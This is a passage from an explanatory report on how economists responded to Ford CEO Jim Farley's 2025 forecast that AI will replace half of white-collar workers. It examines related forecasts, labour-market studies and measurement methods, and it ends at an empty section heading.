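# Economists' responses to Jim Farley's claim that AI will replace half of white-collar workers

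## What did Jim Farley claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

On 27 June 2025, Ford chief executive Jim Farley predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) would replace half of the white-collar workers in the United States, meaning those in office, professional and managerial jobs. Several chief executives made similar forecasts in 2025, and economists mostly responded to them as a group or to Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, whose forecast was more specific than Farley's. The evidence since then is mixed. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab have found little disruption in the job market as a whole, but three Stanford researchers using payroll records have found that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are falling behind their peers.

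### The remark at Aspen

Farley made the claim in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson at the Aspen Ideas Festival. His main subject was the "essential economy", his name for the industries in which people move, build or fix things. *Ford CEO says new technologies like AI are leaving many workers behind* (Mathews, 2025) reported that he cited Aspen Institute research to argue that technology had made white-collar jobs 28% more productive while productivity in the essential economy fell. Employers could not fill openings for factory workers, builders and car technicians. He blamed low public spending on vocational training and a society that looks down on the trades.

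Farley made the forecast while arguing against steering nearly everyone towards a four-year college. Ma (2025), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley warns AI will wipe out half of white-collar jobs*, quotes him as saying, "Hiring an entry worker at a tech company has fallen 50% since 2019," and asking whether Americans really wanted all their children to go there. He then said that artificial intelligence "is gonna replace literally half of all white-collar workers in the ..." and immediately returned to the trades. In The Autopian's *Ford CEO Says Blue-Collar Workers 'Safe'*, his examples of work that AI would not replace were putting up a power line, building a factory and laying a new water system.

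In his quoted remarks, Farley gave no date, method or source for his prediction that AI will replace half of white-collar workers. He credited the Aspen Institute for his productivity figures, but not for this prediction. A TechSpot reporter wrote that he "did not elaborate on his views".

The time frames attached to Farley's prediction come from journalists. Slashdot's *Ford CEO Predicts AI Could Eliminate Half of US White-Collar Jobs* (2025) placed the losses "in the coming years". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Ford's CEO*, wrote that up to half of white-collar jobs could disappear "within the next decade", in an article that Fortune first drafted with the help of generative AI. By April 2026, *Ford CEO Jim Farley says America is sleepwalking past its 'essential economy'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) included the decade in its account of Farley's Aspen remark. Journalists also changed Farley's "is gonna"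 to "could".

Ford also had a commercial interest in the message. The Autopian's writer, who broadly agreed with Farley, pointed out that people who go into the trades will probably drive Ford trucks, and that Farley had mentioned this himself. That interest doesn't make the forecast false, but Farley seems to have made it as a supporting point in a talk about trade schools, and there is no sign that he based it on a labour-market model.

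### Amodei's forecast

A month earlier, Amodei had made a similar prediction. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His prediction covers fewer jobs than Farley's, but it is much easier to check because official statistics track unemployment and the five years end in May 2030.

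The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) without a job. It was 4.1% in June 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported the same rate in August 2026, with 7.0 million people unemployed. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, Amodei's range would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed people.

The Axios reporters also expected the losses to come in stages. Employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace existing staff with AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. If this order is right, hiring would fall well before a wave of layoffs.

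Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay. In May, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as "changing the narrative". In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

### What Farley has said since

Farley continued to campaign for the trades. In a September interview, Axios' *Why Ford's CEO is screaming about an ignored chunk* (2025), he talked about training, permits and the 6,000 technicians his dealerships needed "on Monday morning". Only the reporter mentioned the forecast about white-collar jobs, in an aside. A few days later, Farley said he hoped AI would help blue-collar workers, but that "it's hard to say that today" (Paoli, 2025, *Ford CEO Jim Farley hopes AI will help blue-collar workers*). Ford's *Bonus Episode*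 (2026), a podcast conversation between Farley and the television presenter Mike Rowe, was again about the shortage of trade workers.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ford realized AI wasn't capable of taking human jobs years ago* that over three years Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that worked badly. Engineers are white-collar workers, so in this case Ford's use of AI coincided with more demand for experienced staff rather than the job losses Farley forecast. But Ford was also trying to fix an expensive recall problem at the time, and 350 hires at one carmaker are weak evidence about the whole country.

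Farley made his most specific statement on 30 September 2026, at a media roundtable during a Ford event. He said that most jobs in the trades would both use AI and be "protected from it". He also said that finance work on spreadsheets, call-centre work and entry-level programming "are definitely going to be changed and eliminated" during "at least this first inning" of the technology (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a 'companion'*).

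This claim is narrower than the one Farley made at Aspen. It concerns a few kinds of routine screen work, includes no fraction, and doesn't distinguish between jobs that change and jobs that disappear. It is still consistent with his 2025 claim that AI will replace half of white-collar workers, because "at least this first inning" leaves room for much larger losses later.

### Three meanings of "replace half"

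The most literal reading of Farley's sentence is that half of the people now in white-collar jobs will lose them. This is displacement, the loss of existing jobs because a technology does the work. To check it, economists need to know who lost a job, why, and what happened to them next. Total white-collar employment is not enough, because it might hardly change if most of the people who lost their jobs found other office work.

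Or it could mean that the number of white-collar jobs will fall by half, which is how Ma paraphrased it. That could happen without layoffs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, a tenth of whom leave each year, and hires 100 people a year to stay the same size. If it cuts hiring to 50 a year, it will have 950 employees after one year, about 795 after five, and close to 500 after several decades. This is how Farley's two numbers fit together, since a 50% fall in entry-level hiring would eventually halve a workforce if it lasted and spread to all hiring.

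The loosest reading is that AI will do half of the tasks in white-collar work. What this does to jobs depends on how much more work people want done. If AI saves a share *s* of the labour needed for each unit of output, and output changes from *Q*₀ to *Q*₁, then

employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − *s*) × (*Q*₁ ÷ *Q*₀).

If *s* is one half, each unit of output needs half as much labour. Employment then halves if output stays the same, falls by a quarter if output grows by half, and does not change if output doubles. Farley's figure of a 28% rise in productivity means about 22% less labour for each unit of output, but nobody can tell from that figure alone whether any jobs were lost.

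Measured time savings were far below half when Farley spoke. Paoli cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which computer and mathematical workers used AI for 11.7% of their working hours and saved 2.5% of their time, while managers saved 2.2%. These figures are from 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

### How many jobs is half?

US official statistics have no white-collar category, so the number of white-collar workers depends on which occupations you include. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *E-13. Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker* and are averages for the third quarter of 2026, when 163.0 million people were employed.

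| Occupations counted | People employed | Half | Half, as a share of everyone in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and professional, leaving out healthcare practitioners and education staff | 51.8 million | 25.9 million | 16% |
| Management and professional | 71.6 million | 35.8 million | 22% |
| Management, professional, sales and office | 102.1 million | 51.0 million | 31% |

The widest definition includes shop cashiers, whom few people would call white-collar, and the narrowest excludes nurses and teachers. Farley's own numbers suggest a definition between these two. In a LinkedIn post from June 2025, which The Autopian quoted, he counted 95 million essential workers "who rarely sit behind a desk". Subtracting them from everyone in work leaves about 68 million people, half of which is 34 million.

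If 35.8 million people lost their jobs and all kept looking for work without finding any, unemployment would reach about 25%, above the top of Amodei's range. This gives a sense of how large Farley's claim is, but it is an upper bound for that definition because many would find work or retire.

The jobs he singled out in September 2026 are a much smaller group. They fall mostly within three of the Bureau's categories: office and administrative support (16.2 million people), business and financial operations (10.1 million), and computer and mathematical occupations (7.0 million). Even if every job in all three disappeared, including the many he did not mention, the loss would be 33.3 million jobs, about a third of the broadest white-collar total.

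### Reading the evidence

Much of the research on AI and jobs starts from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Economists often sort occupations into five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed, and compare what happens to employment in each. A high score does not mean that jobs will disappear, because AI may either automate a task or complement the worker, who then does it faster or better. In May 2025, Axios reported that Anthropic's research had found people mostly using its models in the complementary way, and that Amodei expected use to shift towards automation within a couple of years or less. A finding that half of white-collar work is exposed to AI would therefore not, by itself, support Farley's claim.

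Farley's forecast is about an absolute fall in jobs, not a relative one. If employment in one group grows from 100 to 102 while a comparison group grows from 100 to 110, the first group has fallen about 7% behind, yet it has more jobs than before. Economists use comparisons anyway, because a downturn or a rise in interest rates can hurt many kinds of work at once. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026), the unemployment rate for management and professional workers rose from 2.3% to 2.5% between March 2025 and March 2026, while the rate for construction and extraction workers, whose jobs Farley considers safe, rose from 6.1% to 7.6%. Without that comparison, the rise among management and professional workers might look like the start of what he predicted.

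The data come from two main kinds of source. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. It covers the unemployed and the self-employed as well as employees, and records age and occupation. Because it is a sample, it includes few respondents from narrow groups such as programmers in their early twenties. It also has no data for October 2025, when the federal government shutdown prevented collection.

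Payroll records from ADP, a large payroll company, show how many people its client firms pay each month, in enough detail to follow small groups of workers. They leave out other firms, and a person who drops off one payroll may be unemployed, retired or working elsewhere. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys employers every month and corrects the results once a year against tax records that nearly all employers must file (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That survey sorts jobs by industry, not occupation, so an accountant's job at Ford counts as a manufacturing job.

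With these sources, economists can test whether AI is already replacing white-collar workers on a large scale. If management and professional employment halved and all other employment stayed the same, its share of total employment would drop from 44% to 28%, a change that would be easy to see in the data. In the CPS, management and professional employment rose from 70.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 71.6 million a year later, although the Bureau's yearly update of its population estimates can account for part of a change this small. Office and administrative support employment fell by about 300,000 over the same period.

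None of this can refute a forecast without a date, since flat employment in 2026 is compatible with losing half the jobs by 2060. The ten-year period that journalists added makes the claim a little easier to test. To halve in ten years at a steady pace, employment has to fall by 6.7% a year, which would eliminate about 4.8 million management and professional jobs in the first year. Nothing like that has happened. But the decline need not be steady. Axios reported a consensus in 2025 that the change would come "gradually and then suddenly", and in that case employment in the early years would look much as it does now.

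## How did economists answer Farley and other executives?

Few economists answered Farley by name. Christopher Stanton, who studies AI in the workplace at Harvard Business School, came close in a July 2025 interview, Harvard's *Will your job survive AI?*, which opened with the forecasts from Ford and JPMorgan Chase. Asked whether AI would really eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs so soon, he said it was "too early to tell".

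Stanton estimated that AI can do about 35% of workers' tasks. A pessimist would expect those workers' skills to lose value, while an optimist would expect them to spend the time they save on the rest of the job. For example, a professor who hands 20% or 30% of the work to AI would do more of the remainder. Stanton had seen no data that suggested job losses, but he thought the executives' view might be reasonable because computer science graduates were struggling to find work and AI was writing much of the code at young start-ups.

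Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, discussed Farley by name that October. He told Bloomberg TV that Farley's "essential economy" was a good concept because it covers fixing and moving things as well as making them. Summers did not address Farley's forecast about white-collar jobs in the remarks quoted by Ma (2025) in *Larry Summers praises Ford CEO Jim Farley’s concept of the essential economy*.

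### Executives' motives

Other economists and researchers responded to executives as a group. Six days before Farley spoke, the Washington Post published an article on chief executives warning their staff about AI. In an extract in Slashdot's *CEOs Have Started Warning*, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls the announcements "a message to shareholders and board members" as much as to employees. She said that when one company makes a bold statement about AI, others typically follow. The Post also cited a poll in which some chief executives feared losing their jobs within two years if AI brought no measurable gains.

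Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, was just as suspicious. He told the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, in an interview for a February 2026 article in The Atlantic, that technology executives "want us to believe that the market for automation is preordained". The article, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *America Isn’t Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs* (2026), also quotes Farley and Amodei.

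Kinder's point applies less well to Farley than to some other executives, because she was talking about those who said AI would shrink their own companies, and Farley's forecast was about the whole country. An executive's motive for making a forecast also doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, told The Atlantic that people at the AI companies seemed "just as terrified as I am". He has also argued that these companies would not be making hundred-billion-dollar bets if they expected minor effects on the job market, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

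That is decent evidence that the executives believe what they say, but investors can still be wrong. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, recalled that companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable before 2001 because they expected the internet to grow by 25% a year, but it grew by only 10%. In May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had predicted, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*.

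### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that AI would displace 6% to 7% of US workers if firms adopted it widely, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. They examined how repetitive the tasks in more than 800 occupations were, how serious an error would be and how closely the tasks were connected. They expected most displaced workers to find other work, so that unemployment would rise by only about half a percentage point during the transition.

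In June 2026, Briggs raised the estimate to just over 9%, or about 15 million workers over ten years. Part of the increase may come from a change in method. The old estimate used the number of people unemployed at a given time, while the new one counts everyone who leaves a job because of AI, including those who find another quickly. Briggs assumed that each 1% gain in productivity from technology raises the share of jobs destroyed by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. He expects AI to raise productivity by 15%, and 15 × 0.6 gives 9%.

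Briggs also explained how the economy could absorb these workers. In the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026), he said that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. If AI displaced 15 million workers over a decade, or 1.5 million a year, a 5% increase in job creation would be enough to offset the losses. This assumes the losses are spread over the decade. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Briggs warned that the damage would be much larger if the losses came early.

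Even the top of the bank's 2025 range, 14% of everyone in work, is about 23 million people. Half of white-collar workers is 25.9 million people on the narrowest definition. Half of management and professional workers is 22% of everyone in work. Under Briggs's newer rule, AI would have to raise productivity by roughly 37% to 44% to displace that many, even if all the losses fell on that group. He expects a gain only a third to a half as large. However, the rule is based on earlier technologies and might not apply to an AI system that could do whole jobs alone.

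### A job is a bundle of tasks

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, replied directly to Amodei in 2026. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, he assumes that AI will be able to do the tasks of a junior analyst or programmer. He thinks whether those jobs disappear depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks from the rest of the job. If separating them is cheap, the job is a "weak bundle" and AI takes the tasks away. If it is expensive, the job is a "strong bundle", and the worker uses AI but still sells the whole service.

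Accounting contains both kinds. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of losing their work to automation. The United States still has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth through 2034. It projects a 6% fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who record transactions and reconcile ledgers. Garicano's explanation is that an accountant also interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit and is legally responsible for it. He adds that tasks are hard to separate when nobody can predict what a customer will need, or when doing one task makes a worker better at another.

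Radiologists are the usual example. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. An ageing population is part of the reason, so radiology is an imperfect test of Garicano's argument.

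Weak bundles can also account for many jobs. Garicano notes that travel agent employment has fallen by more than 60% since the dot-com boom, a larger fall than Farley predicted for white-collar work, although the remaining agents earn more relative to other workers than they used to. In a talk at Princeton, he said that AI would quickly take over jobs made up of clean, easily checked tasks, unless demand, regulation or a preference for human service protected them. He also accepts that AI is disrupting junior career ladders, which is much of what worries Amodei.

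Workers can still lose their jobs when a strong bundle protects their role. If AI lets one accountant serve as many clients as two could before, the firm still needs an accountant to sign each audit, but it needs half as many accountants unless clients buy more accounting.

### Cheaper work and new work

Whether customers buy more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Call it *ε*, and suppose that labour is a firm's only cost, that AI saves a share *s* of it, and that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers. With constant elasticity,

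employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − *s*)<sup>1 − *ε*</sup>.

If AI halves the labour needed per unit of output and demand does not respond (*ε* = 0), employment halves. With an elasticity of 0.5 it falls by 29%, with an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with an elasticity of 1.5 it rises by 41%.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, has written that demand for healthcare, education and computer code "appears almost limitless". Tawil (2026) quotes him in *The AI Labor Debate* but doubts that this is true of every profession, since companies might not file twice as many lawsuits if lawyers cost half as much. Farming employed 40% of American workers in 1900 but employs under 2% today, because productivity grew much faster than demand for food.

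Early estimates suggest that the jobs AI adds partly offset the jobs it removes. In *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), Goldman Sachs economists found that AI was adding jobs where it helped workers and removing them where it replaced workers, for a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, or about 190,000 in total. By comparison, halving management and professional jobs over ten years at a steady rate would eliminate 4.8 million in the first year.

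People who lose office jobs may also move into new kinds of work. Briggs and Dong point out that about 60% of US workers work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which implies that technology drove more than 85% of job growth since then. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, expects people to spend the money AI saves them on teaching, care, hospitality and live performance, where customers want a human being.

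But the 1940 comparison covers about eighty years, while Amodei's forecast covers five. Retraining is also hard. Tawil cites research on telephone operators in the 1930s and on factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition, many of whom struggled to find new ones. In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether humans "could go the way of horses", which tractors had replaced on farms, a comparison Fortune (2026) retold in an article on Goldman's research. If AI can also do the new tasks, history is a poor guide to how it will affect jobs.

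Farley could be right even if new work appears for everyone. If half of white-collar workers became electricians, nurses and builders, total employment would not fall. The argument that new work will appear is a much better reply to Amodei, who predicted unemployment of 10% to 20%, than to Farley, who wants more people in the trades.

### How quickly will firms adopt AI?

Acemoglu told The Atlantic that history suggests automation will happen "much slower" than technology executives claim. Companies have to connect AI to old computer systems, reorganise the work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took about 40 years to get the main benefits of electricity, because their owners had built them around steam engines and mostly waited for the old equipment to wear out. Checking AI's work also takes time. Tawil notes that if a model is right 99% of the time but nobody knows where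 the errors are, someone may still have to check everything.

Korinek thinks his colleagues misunderstand the technology. Earlier machines were "dumb", so people had to work out how to use them, but he expects smarter machines to "roll themselves out". He also expects competition to speed adoption, because once one consulting firm uses AI to produce reports faster and more cheaply, its rivals have to do the same or explain their higher fees. Stanton, too, said AI is probably one of the fastest-spreading technologies around. In his study with Microsoft researchers, half of the workers who received an AI tool were using it.

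The Atlantic reported in February 2026 that Korinek expected major job losses, with "a very noticeable labor-market effect", as soon as that year. The unemployment rate was still 4.1% in August, so it did not show any such effect.

Autor thinks the harm from job losses depends on how fast they happen. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States lost about 2 million manufacturing jobs, or 13%, in six years, and he says many workers in the affected towns still haven't recovered. Tyrangiel writes that people would barely notice if a profession lost 3% of its workers a year. At that rate, the profession would halve in about 23 years. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument against Amodei's five-year forecast, or against the decade that journalists added to Farley's, but a weak one against Farley's actual claim, because he gave no date.

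Some economists expect AI to change white-collar work greatly but do not predict, as Farley did, that it will replace half of the workers. One is Justin Wolfers of the University of Michigan, who agrees with Farley about which workers AI will affect most. In November 2025, he said that white-collar workers were facing their "Detroit auto worker" moment, because AI was replacing thought as earlier technologies had replaced muscle (Benzinga's *Top Economist Warns White-Collar Workers Are Facing Their 'Detroit Auto Worker' Moment* (2025)). When he testified to Michigan legislators a few months later, he called AI "a white collar revolution" but expected it mainly to supplement office workers, and said that only 10% of American businesses had adopted it (summarised in Ford School's *Wolfers testifies on artificial intelligence at Michigan House hearing* (2026)).

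Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, whose payroll study is the main evidence of harm to young workers, expects AI to change the economy much faster than the Industrial Revolution did. But Tawil lists him and Autor among the economists who think AI could create more jobs than it destroys if companies and governments use it well.

### How opinion moved in 2026

In April 2026, The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* described economists' earlier attitude as "a scepticism bordering on dismissiveness". *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that recent advances had made Acemoglu, for one, more worried about near-term disruption. On a Goldman Sachs podcast that summer, Acemoglu predicted net job losses in routine work over the next five years, while his MIT colleague Neil Thompson expected AI to only partly automate most jobs.

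Economists are divided over how AI will affect the number of jobs. MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists, including Acemoglu and Autor, in June 2026. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to a summary by the newsletter Platformer in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). These forecasts are about total employment, so an economist who expects millions of people to change jobs could still have answered "no net change".

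A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts from 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can finish coding tasks that take a person five days and manage complex business roles. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. They gave the remaining 39% to slower progress.

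The researchers then asked the economists about labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected it to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, equivalent to 10 million jobs, to AI. Some said they were cautious about economic growth because of slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

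| Forecast | Who it covers | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley, June 2025 | White-collar workers | Half, or about 26 to 51 million people | None |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half, with unemployment of 10% to 20% | Within one to five years |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2025 | All workers | 6% to 7% displaced, or about 10 to 11 million | When firms have widely adopted AI |
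| PYMNTS on Goldman Sachs, June 2026 | All workers | Just over 9% displaced, or about 15 million | Over ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid scenario | All adults | About 10 million fewer jobs because of AI | 2050 |

The economists' typical forecast for very capable AI is thus well below even the lowest reading of Farley's "half". But they were far from certain, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario. At the bottom of that range, the labour force would have about 47 million fewer people than at today's participation rate. That is on the scale of Farley's forecast, although ageing would explain some of the fall. Participation is also an imperfect test of his claim, because office workers who move into manual jobs and people who lose their jobs but keep looking for work still count as participating.

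On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised it with Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, and 16 Nobel laureates signed it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories included Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, over "a vastly shorter time frame". According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they listed "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity.

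The statement gives no estimate of how many jobs AI will replace and uses the words "may" and "could", so economists who disagree about the likely losses were able to sign it. Korinek said at its release that it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next".

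## Has AI disrupted the job market as a whole?

Most of the broad evidence up to late 2026 shows little disruption, although signs of slower white-collar hiring have grown. The best-known study, a joint project of Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, appeared on 1 October 2025, three months after Farley spoke. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee examined American employment in the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Alleyne (2025), in *Study*, quotes their conclusion that the job market had "not experienced a discernible disruption".

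Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* summarises three tests based on the reasoning that, if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in the jobs most at risk.

### The mix of occupations

They first looked at the occupational mix, the share of all workers found in each occupation, and asked whether it was changing faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived. The blogger Dave Friedman describes their measure as an "occupational dissimilarity index" built from the CPS household survey. The standard index of this kind adds up the change in every occupation's share, ignoring whether it rose or fell, and halves the total:

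*D* = ½ × Σ |share after − share before|.

Here is how it works in an invented economy with three occupations.

| Occupation | Share before | Share after | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Builders | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Nurses | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

The changes add up to 10 points, and the index is half of that, or 5%. Halving avoids counting the same shift twice, since any share one occupation loses must go to others. An index of 5% means at least 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

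Farley's forecast would produce a much larger number. Halving management and professional jobs would cut their share of employment from 44% to 28%, giving an index of about 16%.

Gimbel and her colleagues found that the mix of occupations had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of computers and the internet. CFO Brew's *AI’s changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* puts the difference from the internet era at 1%, which probably means one percentage point on the index. One point is about 1.6 million people in today's workforce.

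AI is unlikely to explain even that small difference, because the faster change began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The mix changed most in information, finance, and professional and business services, all of which employ many white-collar workers. But those changes also began before generative AI became popular, and the researchers thought large shifts were normal for the information industry.

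The economist Jed Kolko came to a similar view in *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, his 2026 review for Brookings. He found that the mix of jobs had changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after 1984, as computers spread, and after 1996, as the internet did. The change did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when Americans were leaving farms for factories and later for offices.

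### Exposed jobs and the unemployed

The index measures how much the mix of jobs changed but not which jobs grew or shrank. A hospital hiring boom could raise it as easily as a collapse in office work. For their second test, the researchers sorted jobs into high, medium and low exposure by the share of tasks on which ChatGPT could save significant time. If AI were replacing workers, the share of workers in high-exposure jobs should have fallen. They found that the share in each group stayed "remarkably steady".

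In the third test, the researchers used CPS data on unemployed people's last jobs to check whether more of them were coming from exposed occupations. They found no such pattern. This test is weaker than the second because it misses people who lost an office job and quickly took a worse one, people who stopped looking for work, and new graduates who have never had a job to report.

In *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (Roytburg, 2025), Gimbel said that the biggest forces acting on the job market were a slowing economy, an ageing population and a fall in immigration. More than one in four jobless Americans had been looking for work for over half a year, the largest share in about a decade, excluding the pandemic.

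### What the tests can miss

Kinder said the analysis "can tell if the house is on fire" but "can't pick up a stove fire in the kitchen". An occupation with 300,000 workers makes up less than 0.2% of American employment, so the index would barely move even if AI eliminated all of those jobs. Kinder accepted that some translators, creative workers and customer service staff might already have lost work to AI. The researchers considered their findings consistent with evidence that AI was hurting early-career workers.

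The index also doesn't detect job losses spread evenly across occupations. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, each one's share of employment would stay the same and the index would be zero. It would be strange for AI to affect all occupations equally, and the losses would show up in total employment, but this is a reason to read the index alongside the unemployment rate.

Friedman objects that job categories hide changes in the work itself. A programmer who now spends the day checking AI's code still counts as a programmer in the CPS. This is a good objection to the conclusion that AI has changed nothing, but it matters less for Farley's claim, which was about workers losing their jobs.

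A more serious problem for the second and third tests is how to decide which jobs are exposed. The researchers found little correlation between exposure scores and Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot, Claude. People used Claude mostly for coding, and for writing more than the scores would suggest, while people in many other exposed occupations hardly used it. If the high-exposure group contains many jobs that AI has not yet reached, losses in the few that it has reached will be harder to detect in the group as a whole.

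How AI is used also matters. About half of the use of Claude's chatbot complemented people's work, but 77% of business customers' use through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, automated tasks. Kinder expects AI to displace workers when companies redesign their work around it. She and Gimbel both thought clear effects on the whole economy would take years to appear.

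The Budget Lab has updated the analysis regularly. In early 2026, its researchers again found no sharp acceleration in how the mix of jobs was changing, and people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before. "It just doesn't seem like there's major macroeconomic effects here," Gimbel told Fortune (2026). In an update on 14 October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, they still found no connection between their measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

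### Unemployment in exposed jobs

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory tried to account for jobs that are exposed to AI but whose workers hardly use it. Their measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to automated use and half to complementary use. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

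These scores differ greatly from older ones. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and mechanics, scored zero. The measure has its own bias because it relies on one company's products, and Claude is best known for coding.

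Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those with an exposure score of zero. They used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. For example, if unemployment rose from 3% to 4% among the exposed workers and from 5% to 5.5% among the unexposed, the estimate would be half a percentage point. This removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

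They found that the gap had grown slightly since ChatGPT's release, but not by enough to distinguish from zero. They estimated that they could have detected a rise of about one percentage point, so a white-collar recession as bad as 2007–2009, which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, should have been obvious. But one point of that group is roughly 400,000 people, so the study can't rule out substantial job losses.

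The share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI fell by about 14% compared with 2022, with no such fall among older workers. This result was barely statistically significant, and some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to school.

McCrory repeated the unemployment comparison with newer data in July 2026 and again found that exposed workers were doing no worse than others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. One reason he gave was that there is no occupation on the government's list in which Claude handles every task.

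Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland reached a different conclusion in November. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs at a faster rate.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. If a share *s* of employed people become unemployed each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at

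*u* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*).

Suppose the job-separation rate (*s*) is 1% and the job-finding rate (*f*) is 30%. Unemployment is then 3.2%. If *f* drops to 25%, unemployment rises to 3.8% without any extra layoffs. This matches Axios's 2025 account, in which employers stop hiring well before they start replacing staff.

Kaymak's finding conflicts with the Budget Lab's report that unemployment was not lasting longer for people from jobs exposed to AI. The results may differ because Kaymak published nine months later, or because researchers disagree about which occupations are exposed.

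### Why the choice of measure matters

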